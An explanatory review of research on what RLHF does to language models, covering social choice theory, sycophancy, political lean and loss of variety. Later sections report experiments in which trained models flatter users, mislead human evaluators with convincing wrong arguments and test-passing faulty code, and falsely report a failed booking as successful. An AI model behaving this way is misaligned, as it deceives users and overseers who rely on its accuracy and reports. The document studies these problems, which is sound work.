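On many questions, annotators disagree because they want different things, and there is no correct answer to check their preferences against. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard reward learning then ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

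When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as it can, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average chance, which is its Borda score. Predicted chances rise with reward, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual averages to a paper on tournament rankings that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

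The rule can produce surprising results. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Each row below gives the share of annotators who prefer the answer in that row to each of the others.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
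| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest score, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of annotators would choose B over A. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 5, the trained model gives B 82 percent of the time and A 18 percent. If C, which no annotator ranks first, is removed, the reward model scores A above B, and the trained model gives A 88 percent of the time.

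This could easily happen with a language model, because it tends to produce many versions of the same answer. If C is B with a spelling mistake, everyone who compares the two picks B, and B gains wins that have nothing to do with its merits against A. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates in general, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Somebody has to choose how the remedy measures the similarity between two answers.

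Reducing the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label may look like data cleaning, but it can also change which answer ranks first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this before they train the reward model. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Answer A beats both rivals, so it ranks first.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of annotators put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority, and that critics say it favours bland options. A developer may want a bland answer to a question about abortion, but blandness is a defect when a user asks for a poem.

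Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 40 percent and A would win. Hired annotators rarely know enough about one another's choices to try this, but an organised group of users might try it through a feedback button.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it uses the same parameters for all of them. Every annotator can then prefer one answer while the trained model scores another higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof of this by Ge and colleagues for reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit can get some of them wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't measure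 how common they are.

### Strong preferences and small groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring how much people care with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. If these users make up 80 percent of the total and each loses one unit of satisfaction from seeing the information, while each poorer student gains 20, mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 units. But 80 percent of the ratings go against mentioning it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

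Better statistics cannot solve this problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always correctly rank responses by how well they satisfy people on average from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons are available.

The loss can be large in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues summarise results for a model in which satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and a number η measures how sharply it determines annotators' choices. When η is large, annotators pick their favourite almost every time, so their choices show hardly anything about how strongly they feel. If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best achievable average satisfaction. Standard reward learning with no KL term can fall to 1/η or below. For η = 20, these limits are about 10 percent and 5 percent.

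The method works well in many ordinary cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if disagreement is random noise that affects every answer alike, reward learning does rank answers by average satisfaction. Giving little weight to intense feelings can be a safeguard, since a rule that favored whoever felt most strongly would give fanatics influence. Collecting a little more information also helps a lot. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to identify what kinds of people make up the group and how strongly they feel.

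Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined pooling in real data, using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's first RLHF assistant. A single reward model trained on both sets has no labels showing which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on harmlessness and 25 percent for one trained on both. When they instead trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13 percent. They did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

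### What impossibility theorems imply

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is famous for proofs that no voting rule is perfect. The best known, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow set three conditions. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. If the collective ranking places A above B and B above C, it should place A above C. The order of any two options in it should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking whatever the others think, satisfies all three conditions for every possible set of rankings.

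Idealised RLHF has no dictator, respects unanimity, and ranks answers consistently because it gives each one a number. It must therefore break the remaining condition, as it does in the example above, where removing C reversed the order of A and B.

Mishra (2023) draws much stronger conclusions in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would let developers train a chatbot democratically. He also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

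Sen proved that no rule can always protect at least two people's private choices and also avoid outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative. In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, Prude declines and Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred that Prude read it.

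Mishra replaces the book with three statements about a political party, saying that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. His rankings do not produce the contradiction, because the answer "not fascist" satisfies the individual rights in his example and neither of the other answers would suit both annotators better. Sen's theorem is still correct, but it has less force against chatbots than Mishra suggests. A chatbot that adapts to each user can respect everyone's private preferences, though it will sometimes disappoint people who care about what it tells others. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff.

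Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining rankings violates his conditions for some set of rankings, but annotators may not have those rankings. For example, if answers range from gentle to blunt, and each annotator likes an answer less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting between pairs of answers meets Arrow's conditions, at least when the number of annotators is odd. The theorem also assumes that people provide only rankings, so it does not apply directly to a method that measures how strongly they feel.

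A chatbot also does not have to pick one winner. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any single choice would overrule a two-thirds majority, but a chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time treats the groups equally. Halpern and colleagues describe a general version called a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that annotators prefer at least as often as any other mixture in head-to-head comparisons. It also achieves the best possible guarantee of about 2/η. Lotteries have drawbacks for a user who wants the same answer twice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that some of the work connecting such methods to chatbots exists only as preprints.

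*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the classical theorems about elections are difficult to apply to chatbots, because developers choose between settings of a model's many parameters rather than between a few candidates on a ballot.

Pooling preferences always involves a rule, and the choice of rule is partly a moral one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues use social choice theory to help decide who should give feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. They note that a constitution raises the same issue, since people also disagree about which principles belong in it. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, which is sensible whatever one thinks of his use of Sen. Outsiders could then see whether two chatbots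 differ because their annotators had different preferences or because the companies counted the votes differently.

### From a direction to a size

Suppose users express a false belief in 2 percent of conversations. If training raises agreement with those beliefs from 40 to 84 percent, about 9 more conversations in every 1,000 will contain a false confirmation. If it raises agreement from 1 to 7 percent, about 1 more in every 1,000 will. The annotators and the value of β are the same in both cases, and the theorem correctly predicts an increase in both.

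Theorems about training cannot supply the numbers needed to estimate the effect on society. Researchers would need to know how often people express false beliefs to a chatbot, how the starting model responds, how strongly the company optimised it, and what users do next. A user may forget a false claim that muscle turns into fat but act on a false assurance that he can safely stop taking his medication. The calculation for pooled preferences depends just as heavily on facts about people, such as how many students miss a grant and what they lose as a result.

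## Tests of models before and after feedback training

The most direct way to see what RLHF does to a model is to ask it the same questions before and after. Supervised training on written examples also changes a model, so a careful test includes the version that has had only supervised training.

Outsiders can seldom test commercial chatbots before and after feedback training, because companies rarely release the earlier versions. They usually compare finished models from several companies instead. This shows how common a behavior is but not whether RLHF caused it, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and many undisclosed details.

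### InstructGPT: better answers, little change in bias

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who had access to every version of the company's model, compared GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, a version trained only on contractors' demonstrations, and InstructGPT. The contractors rated each version higher than the one before. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had the worked examples. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not simply learned the particular preferences of those who had.

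The contractors also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Liu's prediction that RLHF would widen access to AI relies on this result. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

But the small model did not show one of the main benefits of the training, more truthful answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. People who can only afford a small model might therefore get answers that they like better but that are no more accurate.

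Ouyang and colleagues also counted invented facts in tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should use only information from the text supplied. GPT-3 invented something in 41 percent of its answers and InstructGPT in 21 percent. The version trained only on demonstrations invented facts less often than either. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning that followed reversed some of it.

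The results on toxicity depended on the instructions. When instructed to write respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. These results would make sense if the training mainly taught the model to follow instructions. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social stereotypes. The later study that Harvard's D3 institute summarised found no improvement in truthfulness or toxicity.

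### Sparrow: fewer broken rules, stronger stereotypes

When annotators tried to make Sparrow break one of its rules, they succeeded 8 percent of the time. Sparrow resisted much better than the same underlying model with only a well-written prompt. But Glaese and colleagues found no improvement on five rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. They had collected less data on these subjects to protect their annotators' wellbeing. Sparrow's web searches also often turned up convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes.

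Sparrow wrote eight candidate answers, and its reward models chose among them. When it cited a web page, annotators judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 percent of the time. With the same procedure, the prompted model reached 71 percent and the version with supervised training 76 percent. The prompted model reached 61 percent when it always searched and gave its first answer. Most of the improvement from 61 to 78 percent thus came from choosing among candidates, which used human feedback to train the reward models but did not require changing the chatbot itself.

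An answer can match its source and still be false, so the researchers separately looked up the claims in a small sample of 100 ordinary conversations. They judged about 80 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The people who held these conversations rated Sparrow trustworthy in 69 percent of them, compared with 54 percent for the prompted model without web search.

Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made social bias worse. They scored bias from −1, for a model that always contradicts a stereotype, to 1, for a model that always conforms to it. A model that conforms 55 times in 100 and contradicts 45 times scores 0.10. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. Another test, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, so the right response is to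 admit not knowing. The average score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Scores rose in 10 of 11 categories, and some of the largest increases were for age, disability and physical appearance.

Much of the increase arose because Sparrow had become less willing to say it did not know, and its guesses leaned towards the stereotype. A rule against stereotypes can catch an offensive sentence, but a slight bias across thousands of guesses is not visible in any single conversation. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), reports a similar pattern in another early RLHF model, which wrote more positively about every group than its underlying model did, but had similar biases between groups.

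### Sycophancy in finished chatbots

An early test of sycophancy suggested that RLHF was not its main source. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had imaginary users introduce themselves, for example as a liberal or a conservative, before asking a multiple-choice question. Larger models more often gave the answer that such a user would favour. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and pretrained models without any behaved similarly. A model can learn this habit from web text, where people mostly talk to others who share their views, and RLHF did not remove it.

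Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five finished assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more realistic conversations:

- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the work and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- They replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
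- They hinted at a wrong answer while saying they were unsure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could identify the right poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the human ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model used these features to predict which response the crowdworkers had preferred, and was right 71 percent of the time. With the other features held equal, no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors,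 though more truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

They also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive defence of the misconception to a simple correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favoured the defence, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the defence 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

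Anthropic's researchers also tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. Its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often, although it was already sycophantic at the start. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The same reward model can therefore make a behaviour more or less common, depending on the starting model and the method of optimisation.

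One weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified users' claims by whether they were valid before measuring how far each response agreed. They examined the same Anthropic data and two other collections: Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

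| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded agreement mostly where users were right, which weakens the explanation that human ratings simply teach flattery. But a model could still learn from such data that agreement is rewarded in general. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was morally in the wrong. They rate answers to their own prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but Anthropic's crowdworkers did too and showed much less of this bias. A language model graded the answers in the 2026 study, but it agreed with human judges on about 92 percent of test cases.

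Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 finished chatbots, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. All 14 models have presumably had some preference fine-tuning, so such training does not make a high rate inevitable. On average, models agreed inappropriately about 34 percent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent for users who seemed open to it.

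Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as a chatbot with a memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were invented and the messages deliberately provocative, so these figures do not measure how often such agreement occurs in ordinary use.

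### Whose opinions a model gives

To find out whether feedback training changes a model's apparent opinions, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to every answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of agreement for each question is:

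agreement = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, which usually form a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all". W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four answers and half picks the last. If a model always picks the first, half of its answers would have to move three steps, so W is 1.5 and agreement is 0.5.

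The table compares OpenAI's pretrained model davinci with text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

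Santurkar and colleagues found that the model's agreement with every group in the table fell after RLHF. The RLHF model was closer to liberals and people with high incomes than to other groups, and people often cite the study as evidence that RLHF made models liberal. But the model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and no group of people is that unanimous. It gave the most common view among liberals and moderates as though everyone in those groups held it. For example, it put over 99 percent on approval of Joe Biden.

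The measure also favours indecisive models. In the example above, a model that answered at random would score 0.83, far better than the model with a firm opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner made a stronger version of this objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). When they shuffled the order of the answers, models' responses moved towards chance, so models seemed to best represent the groups whose opinions were most evenly spread. Some of davinci's apparent agreement with poorer and more conservative Americans may therefore not reflect shared opinions.

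The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a newer pretrained model than davinci. A model from AI21 Labs changed much less after its own feedback training. Its agreement with very conservative people fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.778, and its agreement with liberals hardly changed.

Later tests have mostly found that finished chatbots lean left. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most came out left of centre on most tests. Five pretrained models did not, but they answered too incoherently for him to draw a conclusion. Before-and-after tests of opinion generally face this difficulty, because a model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions has no clear position to compare. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*,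 looked for cultural effects by comparing models before and after preference training. The training widened gaps between English dialects and between countries' opinions, although it improved performance in several other languages.

Researchers disagree about whether such questionnaires measure anything that matters when people use chatbots. Santurkar and colleagues made models choose from a list of answers, and said they did not know whether the lean would appear in ordinary conversation. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different ones again when they could write freely. Rewording a question also changed the results. A forced answer can still reveal a tendency, but it would be unwise to use it to predict what a chatbot will tell someone who asks about immigration.

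Personal advice may matter more than opinion polls, because people act on it. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues collected 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to label the main value behind each option and grouped the labels into growth, security, achievement and connection with others. They then made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the two options without giving reasons.

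For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one over the other. If growth and connection conflict in 200 dilemmas and the model chooses growth in 120, growth's win rate is 60 percent. In all three models, connection had the lowest average win rate against the other three values, and growth clearly beat it. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of choices unchanged, so the models weren't just picking the first option.

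This could mean that chatbots encourage people to leave jobs, towns and partners too readily. But Chen and colleagues measured the models against an even split, which is not necessarily good advice. Many people who ask a forum whether to stay with a friend or partner may have good reasons to leave. Chen and colleagues also did not test the models' earlier versions, so their study cannot show whether RLHF produced the preference. A chatbot that can discuss both options at length may also influence people less than these single choices suggest.

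### Loss of variety

The near-certainty of text-davinci-003 is an example of a wider change. *RLHF Deciphered* describes low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's answers are:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. Suppose a model has four ways to finish the sentence "Time is like ..." and uses each a quarter of the time. Its entropy is 2 bits, and 2 to the power H gives 4, the number of equally common answers that would be just as unpredictable. Now suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer one of the four to each of the others, and the annotators are indifferent between the remaining three. The exact solution for RLHF gives:

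| | Favourite answer | Each other answer | Entropy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 2.0 bits | 4.0 |
| β = 5 | 72% | 9% | 1.3 bits | 2.5 |
| β = 10 | 95% | 2% | 0.4 bits | 1.3 |

Even a mild preference removes most of the variety if the optimisation is strong. This is harmless when a question has one right answer, but a loss when somebody wants ideas for a story. Entropy is less useful for long texts, since a model rarely writes exactly the same essay twice. Researchers therefore also count distinct phrases or use another model to compare meanings.

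*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models that had only had supervised training with models that had also had RLHF. RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar kinds of input, but it substantially reduced the variety of their answers. Because both sets of models had supervised training, the comparison is stronger evidence that RLHF caused this loss of variety than a comparison with a pretrained model would be.

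Developers can recover some variety by changing how they penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one such method does this but leaves the model somewhat worse at meeting human preferences. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) considers the loss of variety alongside a second problem, that models become harder to steer towards other perspectives through the prompt. If steering fails, a user who wants a less typical answer cannot get one just by asking.

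Different companies' models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many models requests with no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river" and a smaller group described time as a weaver. Switching to another company's chatbot would therefore add little variety. RLHF may contribute, since similar annotators could reward similar answers, but the companies also pretrain on much of the same web text and sometimes train on text that other chatbots wrote.

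A person who asks for one metaphor may be happy with the river. The loss of variety appears only across many users, for example when a teacher reads 30 essays that begin with the same metaphor. Annotators who compare answers to one prompt at a time never see this repetition, so their ratings don't reward variety.

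## Experiments that train a model on feedback

Researchers can get closer to the cause of a chatbot's habits by training a copy of a model on ratings and comparing it with the original. The feedback experiments described here used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

### Ratings from 75 countries

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings from an earlier project, PRISM, then asked some of the original raters to judge the results. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI model to behave and talked to a selection of 21 language models. They rated up to four replies to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of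 the rater. White, Western and English-speaking people were overrepresented.

Kirk and colleagues started with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and compared four versions:

- The original model had no further training.
- The pooled model had DPO training on everyone's ratings together.
- The individual model had DPO training that also took account of who gave each rating.
- The prompted model had no further training but received a description of the user in its instructions. Some participants got a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters for this version.

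The individual model processes ten extra vectors in front of each prompt, as if they were ten additional words. The vectors for person i are

e_i = V · w_i

where V is a set of components that everyone shares and w_i holds that person's weights. Training adjusted V, the weights and the language model together to minimise α · L(person) + (1 − α) · L(generic). L is the usual DPO loss, calculated once with the person's own vectors and once with a generic set meant for strangers, and α sets the balance between them.

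In September 2025, about two years after the original ratings, 530 participants from 52 countries returned. Each talked with all four versions side by side, without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered.

| Version | Favourite after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original (100-point scale) |
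|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People preferred both tuned models to the original, including when they talked about wellbeing. They said they would pay 43 cents more for a weekly subscription to the individual model than to the original, and 33 cents more for the pooled model, though no one actually paid.

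Pooling such varied preferences did not noticeably reduce the benefit, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. This is encouraging, because there are mathematical reasons to expect pooled training to neglect minorities. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences about chatbots. Less encouragingly, they also suggest that participants may have returned to the same subjects in the same style, so that the pooled model could infer from a message what its writer would like. An average over 530 people also would not show whether some group liked the pooled model less than the original.

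### Which traits the ratings rewarded

The tuned models wrote longer replies, with first replies averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57 percent with each extra 100 characters. Among four otherwise equal replies, one that was 100 characters longer than the rest would be chosen about 34 percent of the time, instead of 25 percent.

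By this estimate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds of beating the original by about 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage on the first reply. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model still had a clear lead over the original.

They also had GPT-5.4 score the replies for sycophancy, relationship-seeking, specificity and opinionatedness. Relationship-seeking is a chatbot's tendency to present itself as a social companion and to foster emotional connection. A specific reply has concrete, tailored content, and an opinionated one takes a clear position.

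| Trait | Change in tuned models (ten-point scale) | Effect of one more point on a participant's rating (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None detectable |

Each effect on ratings is estimated with length and the other three traits held constant. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of what people liked about the tuned models. Specificity contributes about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. More than half of this total comes from a trait that most users would want, and the rest from traits that may not be good for them. These are correlations, so something Kirk and colleagues did not measure might explain part of them.

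The results fit the theorem that training amplifies whatever the reward favours. But relationship-seeking rose more than any other trait, even though participants rewarded it least, so the strength of a preference is evidently not the only thing that determines how much a trait grows.

Sycophancy also built up within conversations. When a user became more flattering or agreeable, the model tended to be more sycophantic in its next reply. Sycophantic replies had a similar but weaker effect on the user.

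Meta had already tuned Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences, so PRISM-X measures only the effect of further preference training. Kirk and colleagues used DPO, and reinforcement learning might have changed the model by a different amount. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it graded the same replies again, but people might not agree with those scores. The table appears to show how the tuned models differ from the original and prompted versions combined, so the difference from the original alone may not be the same. The whole session took 52 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether the preferred models were good for anyone over months of use.

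### Convincing answers and correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the answers people prefer are more accurate, which PRISM-X did not test. It used two tasks with known answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

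The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

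They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They approved the trained models' work more often, but the share of the work that was correct hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
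|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazier. The wrong arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more believable. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself.

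In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible. The software cut each passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

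They then repeated the training for the general reward model, but let both models see the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and required the model to reason before it answered. These changes gave the model a fair chance to learn the right answers, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result mainly to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not become accurate, but the newer model or the reasoning step seems to have prevented the decline.

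The critics retrained a model in only one of the original study's three settings and did not repeat its tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problems, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a section of its version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that common training software also shortens long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper describes its setup as standard practice but mentions neither choice.

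The study remains good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward cannot distinguish the two, but it is weak evidence that this usually happens in RLHF. Developers can avoid the problem in a reading test by giving the reward model the passage. They have no such remedy for personal advice, where the annotator may know as little of the relevant facts as these reward models did.

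### Users who reward harmful behaviour

Carroll had previously co-led an experiment on training with ratings from users instead of hired annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, an algorithm that can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without comparisons. After each round of training, they collected new rated conversations and trained the model again.

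The simulated users sought emotional support, a booking, advice about a risky choice, or a political discussion. In an initial test, they all tended to rate some form of harmful behaviour highly. Within a few rounds, the model began to endorse users' harmful habits, play down risks, agree with extreme political views and report that a failed booking had succeeded. The same training also made larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family behave worse.

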